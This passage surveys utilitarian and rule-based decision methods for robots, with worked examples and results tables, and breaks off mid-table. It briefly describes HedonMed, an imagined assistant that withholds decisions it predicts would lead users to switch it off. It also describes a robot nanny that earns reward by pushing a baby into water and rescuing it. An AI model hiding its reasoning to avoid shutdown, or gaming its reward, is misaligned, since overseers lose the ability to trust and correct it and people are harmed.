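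A robot can instead learn a policy from rewards, and the designers can make the reward a sum over everyone affected. Kuipers's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, is small enough to show how this works. The police hold two partners separately, and each can testify against the other or refuse. The numbers are years in jail, written as negative utilities:

| Choices | Agent | Partner | Total |
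|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Agent refuses, partner testifies | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Agent testifies, partner refuses | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Both testify | −3 | −3 | −6 |

Kuipers uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show how selfish utility maximisation destroys cooperation. An agent that counts only its own years in prison does better by testifying, whatever its partner does. But if the agent counts the total for both prisoners, refusing is better whatever the partner does. It reduces the total from 4 years to 2 if the partner also refuses, and from 6 to 4 if the partner testifies.

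The agent doesn't need to know the table. Suppose it plays repeatedly and keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of the value of each action $a$. After taking an action and receiving the reward $r$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big[r - Q(a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, both estimates start at 0 and the partner always testifies. With the summed reward, the estimate for refusing goes to −2, −3 and −3.5 on its way to −4, while the estimate for testifying goes to −3, −4.5 and −5.25 on its way to −6. The agent learns to refuse. An agent trained only on its own years would approach −4 for refusing and −3 for testifying, so it would learn to testify.

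After training, the agent picks the action with the higher estimate, without adding up anyone's welfare. The welfare total affects its choices only through the reward used in training.

The result is cooperative but easy to exploit, since this agent goes on refusing while its partner testifies and goes free. The update rule counts only the present round, so it has the same weakness as one-shot choice. Suppose that one refusal to cooperate would persuade the partner to cooperate in every later round. The agent would accept a total of −6 once in return for −2 ever after, instead of −4 in every round. With a discount factor $\gamma$, that is worthwhile when

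$$-6 + \frac{-2\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{-4}{1-\gamma},$$

which means that $\gamma$ must be above 0.5. To learn this, the agent would have to include the value of later rounds in its updates and remember how its partner had behaved.

Training a household robot this way is harder, because a robot that learned about wet floors by trial and error would learn from people's falls. It would have to do much of its learning in simulation, which again depends on somebody's model. Designers would also need a number for each person's welfare in every round of training. Cloos hoped to place the Utilibot's planner in a larger learning system but left this to future research.

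### Settling for good enough

Another way to reduce the calculation is to satisfice, which means choosing an option that is good enough, even if it isn't the best. Suppose a robot quickly finds a plan worth 6. The best plan is worth 7, but finding it takes another twenty seconds, and each second reduces the value by 0.1. The longer search ends with 7 − 2 = 5, so the robot should have stopped at the first plan. It can't know this in advance, but its designers could set a threshold based on the usual gain from longer searches.

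*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes HedonMed, an imagined future medical assistant that is a satisficing utilitarian machine. In each choice, HedonMed takes into account the resources needed to gather information and calculate. The paper defines a decision as adequate if it increases happiness for some people without causing anyone unhappiness.

That condition is stricter than "good enough" suggests. In the kitchen, mopping straight away fails because its expected utility for Ben is −11. Asking him first, and mopping only if he is staying out, passes on average because it is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 to Ana and 0.7 × 4 − 1 = 1.8 to Ben. But many medical choices leave somebody worse off, and then there may be no adequate option. The paper doesn't apply the condition consistently, since it ends by giving machines a single duty "to produce the greatest good", which again requires them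 to maximise.

HedonMed falls back on ILS rules when its internal clock indicates that it won't finish calculating in time. The paper's example is a hospice patient whose relatives disagree about morphine. Some fear it will dull the patient's last days, and others think the relief matters more. Until somebody has established the facts and probabilities, the patient can reasonably follow a rule such as taking the medicine the doctor prescribes. HedonMed keeps calculating in the meantime, and its final answer replaces the rule.

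Kim and colleagues relax a different requirement. Under their principle, an agent may take an action only if it can rationally believe that no other ethical option has higher total expected utility. An honest mistake about the consequences doesn't make the choice wrong. The principle applies only to options that pass two other tests: everyone could act for the same reasons, and the action respects other people's autonomy.

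"Can rationally believe" is a weak condition, since it means only that the agent isn't rationally required to deny the claim. In the kitchen, where the robot can only mop or wait, mopping is better if the chance that Ben walks through is below 0.2. If the robot's evidence supports any figure from 0.1 to 0.3, it could rationally believe that mopping is best, or that waiting is. The principle permits both, so the robot still needs a procedure for choosing between them.

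### When the rule leads to a worse result

Critics object that following rules will sometimes make a robot do less good than it estimates it could. Suppose the Utilibot has a rule against giving aspirin for a stroke, but estimates that a patient has a clot with probability 0.95. Giving aspirin then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, while withholding it has a value of 0. If well-being is what matters, following the rule here seems pointless.

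Defenders can reply that the robot's probability estimates may be wrong. Aspirin is worth giving only if the probability of a clot is above about 0.91, so when the robot assigns 0.95, an overestimate of five percentage points would make the exception harmful. If only 85% of those patients have clots, breaking the rule loses 6.5 on average. Varner recommends similar caution in people. In the passage quoted in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, he writes that someone who has properly absorbed ILS rules hesitates to break them even when clear thinking favours doing so. HedonMed lacks this protection, because its finished calculation always overrides the rule.

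If testing shows that the robot's estimates are reliable, this reply no longer works. The designers should then add the exception to the rule. Mill recommends much the same for lying, where he wants people to recognise the exceptions and define their limits. This approach does not cover cases nobody foresaw.

Rules also have value because other people rely on them. Mill argues that a convenient lie does more harm than its immediate effects suggest, because it weakens the trust people place in one another's word. Suppose the robot never mops between six and eight in the evening, which saves Ben from checking the floor and is worth 1 to him each day. An exception once a week might gain 5 a week, but if it made Ben start checking every evening, it would lose 7.

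People don't always trust a robot more for following rules, though. Kuipers cites a study by Malle and colleagues in which people blamed humans for making the utilitarian choice in dilemmas like the trolley problem, where sacrificing one person saves several, but blamed robots for not making it. So a robot that stuck to a rule while more people died might lose the public's confidence. HedonMed would take such reactions into account, and would withhold a decision if it predicted that everyone would find it so inhumane that they would switch the system off. This might keep HedonMed in use, but its users could no longer tell from its advice what it had calculated.

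In some cases, breaking the rule would still do more good, nobody would lose trust, and the robot's estimate is correct. Following the rule is then wrong by the utilitarian criterion. A defender of rules can accept this, because designers choose between whole machines rather than single actions. Designers would prefer a robot that broke the rule only when it should, but they may not be able to build one. If a robot that can make exceptions gains 4.5 from each correct exception and loses 6.5 from each wrong one, more than 59% of its exceptions must be correct for it to do better than a robot that always follows the rule.

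## The case for planning without letting total utility decide alone

A robot can plan many steps ahead without always choosing the plan with the highest total well-being. Some researchers in machine ethics favor this approach because, although they agree that a robot must consider the consequences of its actions, they want rules, duties or several competing moral theories to limit or override the goal of maximizing total well-being.

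### Resuscitate now or recharge

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) imagine a care robot in a hospital with three patients in separate rooms. The patients can call it for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. Moving between rooms drains its battery, and once it starts charging it can't stop until the battery is full.

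Suppose the robot is with a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to resuscitate them, but not to return to the charging station afterwards. If other patients are likely enough to need resuscitation later, recharging has the higher expected utility. For example, if two others will each need it with probability 0.8, and every attempt works, recharging saves 1.6 lives on average and resuscitating now saves one. Recharging was also the better choice in the earlier battery example once the robot looked ahead, but here the robot would have to leave a dying person to do it.

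Baum and colleagues give two arguments for staying. Some ethicists think that the robot ought to save the person whose life is at stake when it decides, whatever it could do later. Even an ethicist who disagrees would probably not want anyone to build a robot that leaves to recharge, because people who saw it leave would not trust it.

The argument from trust is about consequences, so a utilitarian can accept it. If staff stopped calling the robot, it would save fewer people. In the example, recharging saves 0.6 more lives than staying, so the robot should stay if the loss of trust would lead to more than 0.6 additional deaths. Baum and colleagues grant that this reply might work for a complete moral agent, which would take its effect on trust into account, but they answer that robots are not such agents. But the designers could estimate the effect and either add it to the utilities or give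 the robot a rule based on it, so this answer doesn't count against utilitarianism as a standard for judging robots.

The argument about the person in front of the robot is more fundamental, because it would still apply if nobody ever found out. But it needs a reason to put this patient first. The figure of 1.6 already allows for the chance that the others won't need help, so uncertainty about them can't be the reason. A defender could appeal to a duty to rescue someone who needs help now, but a utilitarian would ask why that duty should outweigh a larger number of later deaths.

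Baum and colleagues propose ranked principles that remove options before the robot compares utilities. In the hospital, the robot must answer a high-priority request. If the request has low priority and the robot lacks the power to do the task and return, it must recharge. Otherwise it may answer the request or recharge, and chooses by expected utility.

This would guarantee that the robot stays with the dying patient, but only if it knows what each request is for. In their hospital, requests carry no priority because patients might exaggerate to get faster service, so the robot has only probabilities for what each request is about. Baum and colleagues therefore replace the filter with a sum. Each principle that might apply supports an option with a force equal to the principle's importance multiplied by the probability that it applies. The robot adds these forces to each option's expected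 utility and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that a call is for resuscitation, and otherwise it is for a minor task that the robot does not have enough power to do. If the rescue principle has an importance of 100 and the recharging principle 10, answering scores 0.05 × 100 = 5 and recharging scores 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If the two actions have equal expected utilities, the robot recharges. It would answer only if the rescue principle had an importance above 190. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could prove such a robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the smallest hope of one.

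The sum also depends on the units. In their illustration, an option with a moral force of 18 and an expected utility of 3 beats one with 10 of each, by 21 to 20. In decision theory, doubling every utility normally doesn't change the choice, but here the totals become 24 and 30, and the robot picks the other option. So the designers have to decide how much moral force a unit of utility is worth. They could restore the guarantee by giving a principle infinite importance. Baum and colleagues favour strict filtering for dangerous machines such as autonomous weapons, even though it may sometimes leave the machine with nothing it is allowed to do.

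### Judging a plan from each of its outcomes

Kolker and colleagues discuss the Utilibot and object to making decisions by utilitarianism alone. They say it gives every outcome a single number without a clear or agreed method for finding that number. Their planner looks ahead as the Utilibot's does, but it can apply several moral theories at once.

In their example of Hal, who has lost his insulin, stealing his neighbour Carla's supply now is worth −5 and waiting two hours for a delivery is worth −8.4. Hal could also wait an hour and then steal the insulin if he is still alive, which is worth −6 + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. A utilitarian would tell him to steal it now, while an absolute rule against theft would require him to wait for the delivery.

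To choose between such plans, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, use a procedure that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed for decisions under uncertainty. They explain hypothetical retrospection with Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice, because the chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple, whereas someone who took the apple has to admit to passing up that chance. The coin toss is therefore the better choice, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require working out how many apples a holiday is worth.

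The planner applies this idea in four steps:

1. It discards any plan that another plan matches on every theory and beats on at least one.
2. For each possible outcome of each remaining plan, it forms an argument that the plan was right even though it led to that outcome.
3. It looks for attacks between arguments for different plans. One argument attacks another if, according to some moral theory, its outcome is better and its plan was also expected to be better. The second condition stops the planner from blaming a good decision for bad luck.
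4. It adds up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments face an attack, counting an outcome again if another theory also attacks it. This total is the plan's non-acceptability, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest.

Suppose the planner in Hal's case ranks utilitarianism and the rule against theft equally. It discards the plan of stealing after an hour because that plan breaks the same rule as stealing now and has a lower expected utility. The two remaining plans are to steal now or to wait throughout.

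If Hal waits, he dies with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. In each outcome where he dies, a utilitarian can object that he and Carla might both have lived if he had stolen the insulin, and that stealing had the higher expected utility. Waiting therefore has a non-acceptability of 0.84. Stealing faces no utilitarian attack, even in the outcome where both die, because it had the higher expected utility. But every outcome of stealing involves theft and no outcome of waiting does, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 1. The planner therefore selects waiting, although waiting leads to 0.84 deaths on average and stealing to 0.5.

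The planner would give the same advice if stealing were certain to save Hal and harm nobody, since the scores would still be 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing. Non-acceptability measures how likely it is that someone could fault the decision, not how serious the fault is. Two theories with equal rank therefore don't have equal influence. A plan that is sure to break an absolute rule scores 1, which waiting could reach only if Hal were certain to die. The designers can avoid this by ranking utilitarianism above the rule. The rule's attacks on stealing then no longer count, and Hal steals the insulin.

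The researchers tested the planner on a longer version of the story, with a delivery due in 200 minutes and a decision every ten. Without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step and Carla a 0.1 chance. Hal may be arrested on the way to Carla's house, where he has to search for the insulin and can leave money for it. The planner treats Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare as separate theories instead of combining them into a single total.

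| Theories and their ranks | Hal's plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and no stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and no stealing without compensation, both above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger payment | 0.147 |

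Two further configurations gave every step a cost and capped the expected total cost. The planner then chose a compromise, the best plan for Carla that stayed under the cap. Average run times for the seven configurations ranged from 52 to 77 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. However, the model has only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems because the number of outcomes to compare can grow exponentially.

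In the fourth row, Hal steals despite an equally ranked rule against it, the opposite of the result in the two-hour version. This is probably because he usually dies before he reaches the insulin, and in those outcomes he hasn't stolen anything, while waiting the full 200 minutes means almost certain death. So a rule with the same wording and rank can determine the choice in one model and have little effect in another. The experiment shows that the planner responds to the ranks it is given. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of ranks to owners, regulators and the people affected, and they judged the results only against their own intuitions.

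### A moral limit on the whole plan

Another approach keeps morality out of the robot's rewards altogether. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, have the robot solve

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ for the robot's task and $\rho(\pi)$ is true if the policy is morally acceptable. They give two reasons for the separation. Small changes to a reward can change behaviour in ways nobody expects, and putting a task and an ethical theory into one number requires an exchange rate between things that may have none.

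The condition covers the whole policy, so it can rule out a harmless first move that leads to trouble later, like the one that trapped Dennis and colleagues' robot.

Svegliato and colleagues offer three conditions, each a simplified version of a moral theory:

- Under divine command theory, the robot may take no action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state.
- Under prima facie duties, each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a set tolerance.
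- Under virtue ethics, the robot may do only what a moral exemplar has done in the same state.

Suppose a hospital robot can deliver meals by a fast route, with a reward of 10 and an expected penalty of 0.10 for endangering people, or by a slow route, with a reward of 7 and an expected penalty of 0.01. If the tolerance is 0.05, the robot can't always take the fast route, but it can choose it at random with probability 4/9 and take the slow route otherwise. The expected penalty is then exactly 0.05, and the expected reward rises from 7 to 8.33.

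Similarly, the self-driving car in the researchers' simulations sometimes drove faster on the first road under the duties condition because the tolerance allowed it. A pedestrian might object to a car that uses its tolerance this way. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

The simulations also measured the "price of morality", the largest loss of value that the condition causes in any state. On three trips through an invented city, a ban on hazardous driving reduced the value by 15% to 20%. Banning inconsiderate driving as well raised the loss to between 21% and 28%. For the duties condition, the loss was 16% to 24% at the strictest tolerance and 7% to 19% at the loosest. A car that had to copy cautious drivers and avoid motorways and crowded places lost between 30% and 94%. These figures show a developer how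 much travel time each condition adds, but not how many injuries it would prevent.

The researchers also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car obey a set of requirements. It could break a speed rule at most once per trip on average, and could never drive fast in heavy pedestrian traffic. Each expert did the task twice, once by changing the rewards and once by setting duties, penalties and a tolerance. With duties, every policy was the fastest one that met the requirements. With rewards, most policies were either too slow or broke the rules too often. Setting duties took 24 minutes on average, and changing rewards took 45.

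The study suggests that people make fewer mistakes when they can write a limit directly as a constraint. But it was small, and a requirement such as "at most once on average" is already a constraint, which gave the constraint method an advantage. A requirement such as "treat a minute's delay as equal to a one-in-a-million risk of injury" would probably have been easier to write as a reward.

The same researchers soon applied the approach to utilitarianism in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021). They simulate cars merging from two lanes into one, where a car with right of way can let another in or drive on. Their utilitarian condition allows an action only if its expected total value for the other drivers is within a tolerance of the best total available. Some action always has the best total, so the car always has at least one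 policy that meets the condition.

Their Golden Rule condition forbids any action that would lower another driver's expected value by more than the tolerance. When the researchers added an extra risk of accidents, no policy could meet this condition at tolerances below 0.5. A third condition, modelled on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, requires the car to do about as well as other drivers would in its situation, ignoring facts such as who has right of way. No policy could meet this condition unless the tolerance was at least 1.5, and sometimes higher, depending on which facts the car ignored.

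Nashed and colleagues count this as an advantage of the Golden Rule, because it makes developers ask whether they should be building the system at all. Such a warning is useful during design, but it is less helpful to a robot already at work when two patients collapse in different rooms. If the robot must never leave a patient who needs resuscitation, every option breaks the rule, and someone must already have given it a second rule for such cases. Baum and colleagues set this problem aside. Kolker and colleagues' planner always returns a plan, because at least one always has the lowest non-acceptability.

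More recent work applies similar ideas to robots that learn by trial and error. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns a separate policy for fulfilling each moral obligation. The rewards used in training don't have to encode trade-offs between obligations, because the agent settles them using a ranking of its reasons. The ranking is partial, so some pairs of reasons may be unranked.

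### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small grid worlds for testing whether learning agents can follow ranked norms. Most are versions of the trolley problem. The agent has to reach a goal square while a trolley heads towards people, animals or robots, and the agent may be able to pull a lever or push someone onto the track.

In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls the lever, and one dies if it pushes that person in front of the trolley. The agent's score is a weighted average of how well it follows each norm. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm's weight is 1 plus the sum of the weights below it, all divided by a small number such as 0.01. With two norms the weights are 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would get 20,200. Even a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs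 everything below it.

Here the two norms are to avoid causing personal harm and to minimise deaths. The scores for each ranking work out as follows:

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When avoiding personal harm ranks first, an agent that lets five people die scores only 0.002 less than one that saves two of them. The order is correct, but the average score barely reflects how many people died, and a high score may mean only that the agent didn't push anybody.

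The researchers trained four kinds of agent and compared them with one that moved at random. Standard PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common learning method) received rewards only for the task. Shaped PPO had the moral cost subtracted from its reward. The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimisation), are safe reinforcement learning methods, which try to maximise reward while keeping the cost below a limit. These are four of the 14 sets of results:

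| Scenario and top priority | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lever, fewest human deaths | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 | 0.297 |
| Seventh lever scenario, fewest human deaths | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 | 0.051 |
| Push or lever, no personal harm | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 | 0.467 |
| Push, lever or self-sacrifice, no personal harm | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 | 0.955 |

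Shaped PPO had the best score in all 14. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random in 13, and CPO did so in two. Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe learning methods often fail on ranked norms.

Svegliato and colleagues advise against mixing moral costs with task rewards, yet the agent trained that way did best here. This result counts against any general claim that moral concerns don't work as rewards, but that agent had an advantage. Its moral cost used the same weights as the final score, so it was trained on what the test measured, while the constrained agents only had to keep the cost below a limit. The results also concern agents that learn by trial and error, and a planner that already has an accurate model might meet its constraints without difficulty.

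### Putting the same concerns into the utilities

A utilitarian could try to correct the robot's behaviour in the hospital by adding a penalty for leaving a dying patient. If each life counts as 1 and the penalty is $K$, the robot recharges only when it expects to save more than $1 + K$ lives later. With a penalty of 1, it would stay in the original example, where it expects to save 1.6 lives by recharging, but it would leave if it expected to save three. Any finite penalty only moves the threshold, which supports Baum and colleagues' claim that every assignment of utilities will fail in some case. An infinite penalty works like an absolute rule and has the same problem when two patients collapse at once.

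Constraints also have implicit exchange rates. In the meal-delivery example, the fast route adds 3 to the reward and 0.09 to the expected penalty. When the robot limits its use of that route to four times in nine, it gives up 3 / 0.09, or about 33, units of reward for each unit of penalty it avoids. If hot meals mattered more and the fast route added 6, the same limit would imply a rate of about 67. A utilitarian can fairly ask why endangering someone should count for twice as much because hot meals matter more. Supporters of constraints can reply that a patient is entitled to a limit on risk that doesn't rise with the value of other people's meals.

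Rewards may also be more predictable than Svegliato and colleagues fear. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez Aguilar, 2021) proposes a way to design a learning environment so that the agent is formally guaranteed to learn ethical behaviour. The guarantee still depends on the designers specifying that behaviour correctly.

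A robot with such rewards is still utilitarian only if its penalties stand for harm to someone's well-being. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning follows the logic of act utilitarianism because the agent always seeks the most reward, but a reward can measure anything. A penalty for leaving the patient is utilitarian if it stands for the fear and lost trust that leaving would cause. A penalty for theft as such, even where nobody is worse off, doesn't stand for anyone's well-being, so a robot that includes it is no longer maximising a utilitarian total. The same is true of a special weight on keeping a commitment, like that of the dutiful rescue agent in Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' study, because a utilitarian can include such commitments only for the good they do.

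Absolute rules are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Kolker and colleagues (2023) report Hansson's point that forbidding any action with some chance of breaking a rule would be too restrictive. For example, a household robot forbidden to take any risk of causing a fall could never mop the floor. The usual remedy is to apply the rule only when the chance of breaking it is above a threshold of, say, 1%. If designers allow a higher risk when the benefits are greater, they are close to weighing expected utilities again. But a threshold fixed at 1% would stop the robot from crossing a wet floor at a 1.1% risk of causing a fall, even when that is the quickest way to reach someone who has stopped breathing.

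## Can welfare be added up across people and over time?

A designer who wants every reward to stand for someone's well-being still has to fit a whole household into one number per step. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds rewards over time, and utilitarianism adds welfare over people. Together they give

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, u_i(s_t),$$

where $u_i(s_t)$ is person $i$'s welfare at step $t$, $w_i$ is that person's weight and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The inner sum is the reward. The formula works only if everyone's welfare comes in a common unit, each person's welfare over a period is the total of its moments, and one discount factor suits everybody.

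The first Utilibot, with its single user, needs only the sum over time.

### A common unit

The lottery test that turns preferences into utilities does not fix each person's zero point or unit. In the kitchen example, mopping straight away was worth 6 to Ana and −11 to Ben, a total of −5, so the robot waited. If the designer doubles all of Ana's utilities, they still describe the same preferences, but the total becomes 12 − 11 = 1 and the robot mops. Adding 100 to all her utilities would not change the robot's choice, because it would raise every option's total equally.

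The economist Harsanyi (2008) makes the same point in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* by distinguishing levels of welfare from differences in welfare. Adding up welfare requires only comparing one person's gain with another's loss, whereas a robot that always helped the worst-off person would have to compare levels to identify that person.

In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that comparing welfare between people is meaningless, since nobody can observe another person's mind. Harsanyi replies that people make these comparisons all the time, for example when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He assumes that the same psychological laws apply to everyone, and that genes, education and experience explain why tastes differ. A comparison is then an estimate of a fact, so it can be wrong and still be meaningful. He concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging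 how much pleasure other people get from abstract art that one doesn't enjoy. Household robots mostly deal with falls, burns and lost sleep, which are among the easier cases.

That makes comparison possible in principle but doesn't supply the numbers. Nashed and colleagues suggest normalising people's values when their scales don't match. A common method gives each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 100. In the kitchen, a mopped floor then raises Ana's score from 0 to 100. Ben's scale runs from a fall on a clean floor (−496) to a clean floor without a fall (4), so mopping lowers his expected score only from 99.2 to 97. The robot mops because the rescaling has made Ana's clean floor worth as much as sparing Ben a serious injury.

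In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing welfare between people by using an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If that increase is the unit for everyone, everyone's happiness is measured on the same scale. But someone who notices finer differences gets more units out of the same range of experience, and a designer would have to decide whether that person's welfare should count for more.

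### Harsanyi's theorem

Even with a common unit, why add? Bentham gave no argument for summing, as Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied one. His theorem concerns a fixed, finite group of people and lotteries over outcomes whose probabilities everyone accepts. It has three conditions:

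- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person obeys the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

It follows that the overall ranking is given by a weighted sum of individual utilities. By the Pareto condition, two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on people's expected utilities. For two people with expected utilities $x$ and $y$, write the overall value as $f(x, y)$. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each person's expected utility, and by the second condition it averages the overall value too. So $f$ of an average is always the average of $f$,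 which means $f$ must have the form $w_1x + w_2y + c$.

The theorem shows that weights exist but does not determine their values. Doubling all of Ana's welfare scores and halving her weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so a designer who accepts all three conditions still has to compare Ana's welfare with Ben's. Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights, in which an observer has an equal chance of being anyone in the group, also depends on this comparison.

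Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the sum in the theorem may not be a sum of well-being, because utilities derived from lotteries may reflect how a person feels about gambling as well as how good the outcomes are. Greaves answers that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, and that lotteries are a legitimate way to give it one. She regards the dispute as largely about words. Even if she is right, the designer still has to choose which scale the robot will use, because a scale built from lotteries and one built from reported happiness can give different totals.

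Another objection concerns fairness. If a robot has one dose of medicine for two equally ill patients, and giving it to either would be equally good, the second condition implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to the first patient. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives both a chance. A utilitarian can count a patient's resentment at always losing ties as a loss of welfare, but not the unfairness itself.

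### Who is in the sum

The theorem assumes that the group of people is already given, but a designer has to choose it. Nashed and colleagues call this group the moral community, meaning everyone whose welfare the system should take into account. Applying their utilitarian condition requires knowing, for each member, which situations that person can be in, how good each one is for them, which one they are probably in now, and how the robot's actions are likely to change it.

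In their lane-merging simulation, the car counted only other motorists. The researchers acknowledge that a real moral community for the road could include cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers and nearby businesses. They also tested a car that counted the right people but had poor information, by replacing its model of how its actions affect other drivers with uniform guesses. Counting those drivers then made no difference, because the car couldn't tell which action would help them. It drove on at every tolerance, exactly like a car with no moral condition.

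Robots that follow duties have the same problem, but it is harder to see. A duty to tell the truth covers only those who can communicate, and a duty to stay in lane may do little for cyclists. An explicit list of those who count at least lets someone notice who is missing. Nashed and colleagues recommend drawing it up with the people affected, because developers often lack local knowledge. For a robot vacuum cleaner, this might add the downstairs neighbour it wakes and the residents' cat, whose welfare many utilitarians would count.

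### Does later welfare count for less?

Bentham's list of what gives a pleasure its value includes nearness in time, which suggests that a later pleasure is worth less. Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness, though effects on later people are less certain. Frank Ramsey assumed no discounting of later well-being in his 1928 theory of saving, and called the practice ethically indefensible and a product of weak imagination. If Ben breaks his hip on Friday, it hurts as much as it would have on Monday, so a household robot planning on Monday has no reason to give Friday's fall less weight unless it is less likely to happen.

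Designers of endless MDPs still discount to keep the totals finite, but the exact factor may not matter. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that for an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1. In the battery example, recharging is optimal at any factor above 0.618, so a designer who cares equally about all times can pick 0.99 and get the right policy. How close the factor must be to 1 depends on the model and is difficult to determine.

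The discount factor has a factual basis if it is read as the chance that the process continues, but designers have to specify which process. A robot with a 0.9 chance of surviving each step should discount the good it will do by acting later, but not the harm it has already set in motion. If it sprays the fruit on the counter with cleaner and then breaks down, someone can still eat the fruit, so discounting the poisoning by the robot's chance of survival would be a factual mistake, even for someone who accepts discounting.

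A finite horizon gives equal weight to every step it covers, but it leaves out everything afterwards, which suits a robot hired for a day better than one that lives with a family.

The remaining alternative is to maximise average reward per step over the long run. This treats all times alike, but events that happen only finitely often don't affect the average. A robot that lets Ben fall once and works perfectly ever after has the same average as one that never lets him fall. Designers can break such ties by comparing the rewards received before the averages settled down, which means partly going back to comparing totals.

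*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) cites results showing that no rule for ranking endless futures can both treat every generation equally and always prefer a change that benefits some and harms none. For example, if good and bad days alternate forever, turning one bad day into a good one improves that day and makes no other day worse. But both futures still contain infinitely many good days and infinitely many bad ones, so reordering the days of one gives the other, and a rule that ignores order altogether must rank them equal. A household robot can avoid this problem because it will not run forever, but its designers then need to estimate when it will stop.

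### Lives and sequences of events

Even without discounting, a total leaves out the order in which things happen. Three years of welfare at 2, 4 and 6 add up to 12, and so do three years at 6, 4 and 2, but most people would rather have the life that improves. A yearly discount factor of 0.9 widens the mismatch by giving the falling life a higher score (11.22) than the rising one (10.46).

The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that the welfare of a life is not a function of the welfare of its moments. He thinks the relations between events matter, so giving later years more weight would not meet his point. He compares two marriages. In one, ten bad years end in divorce and a happy remarriage. In the other, the couple learn from the bad years and become happy together. The moments could be equally good in both lives, but in the second the bad years were of some use. Someone who thinks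 a life is worth just what it feels like to live it will deny that this usefulness adds anything beyond the couple's later satisfaction.

Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, give a more practical reason not to attach utilities to single states. They imagine a robot nanny that assigns a utility of 0.5 to having rescued a baby and −0.2 to the baby being in the water, so it gains 0.3 each time it pushes the baby in and pulls it out again. They propose scoring whole sequences instead, so that a single rescue scores well and a rescue followed by a push and a second rescue scores lower. They also want each repetition of the same events to affect the score less, but they found it hard to meet all their requirements with one formula.

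Their example is a good warning about rewards, but it isn't an objection to adding up welfare. The robot pushes the baby in only because somebody rewarded the rescue itself. A rescued baby is no better off than one who was never in the water. If the numbers measured the baby's welfare, being dry might score 0 and being wet −0.2, so every push would lower the total. The welfare total does leave out responsibility. A robot that pushes a baby in gets the same score as one that lets the baby fall in, if the outcomes match, and Yun and colleagues want to distinguish them.

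### Two people with different discount factors

Now put people and time together. Ana discounts at 0.9 per step and Ben at 0.5. The robot gives them equal weight and adds their discounted values, so a benefit worth 1 to each of them has the following combined weight:

| Steps from now | Ana | Ben | Sum |
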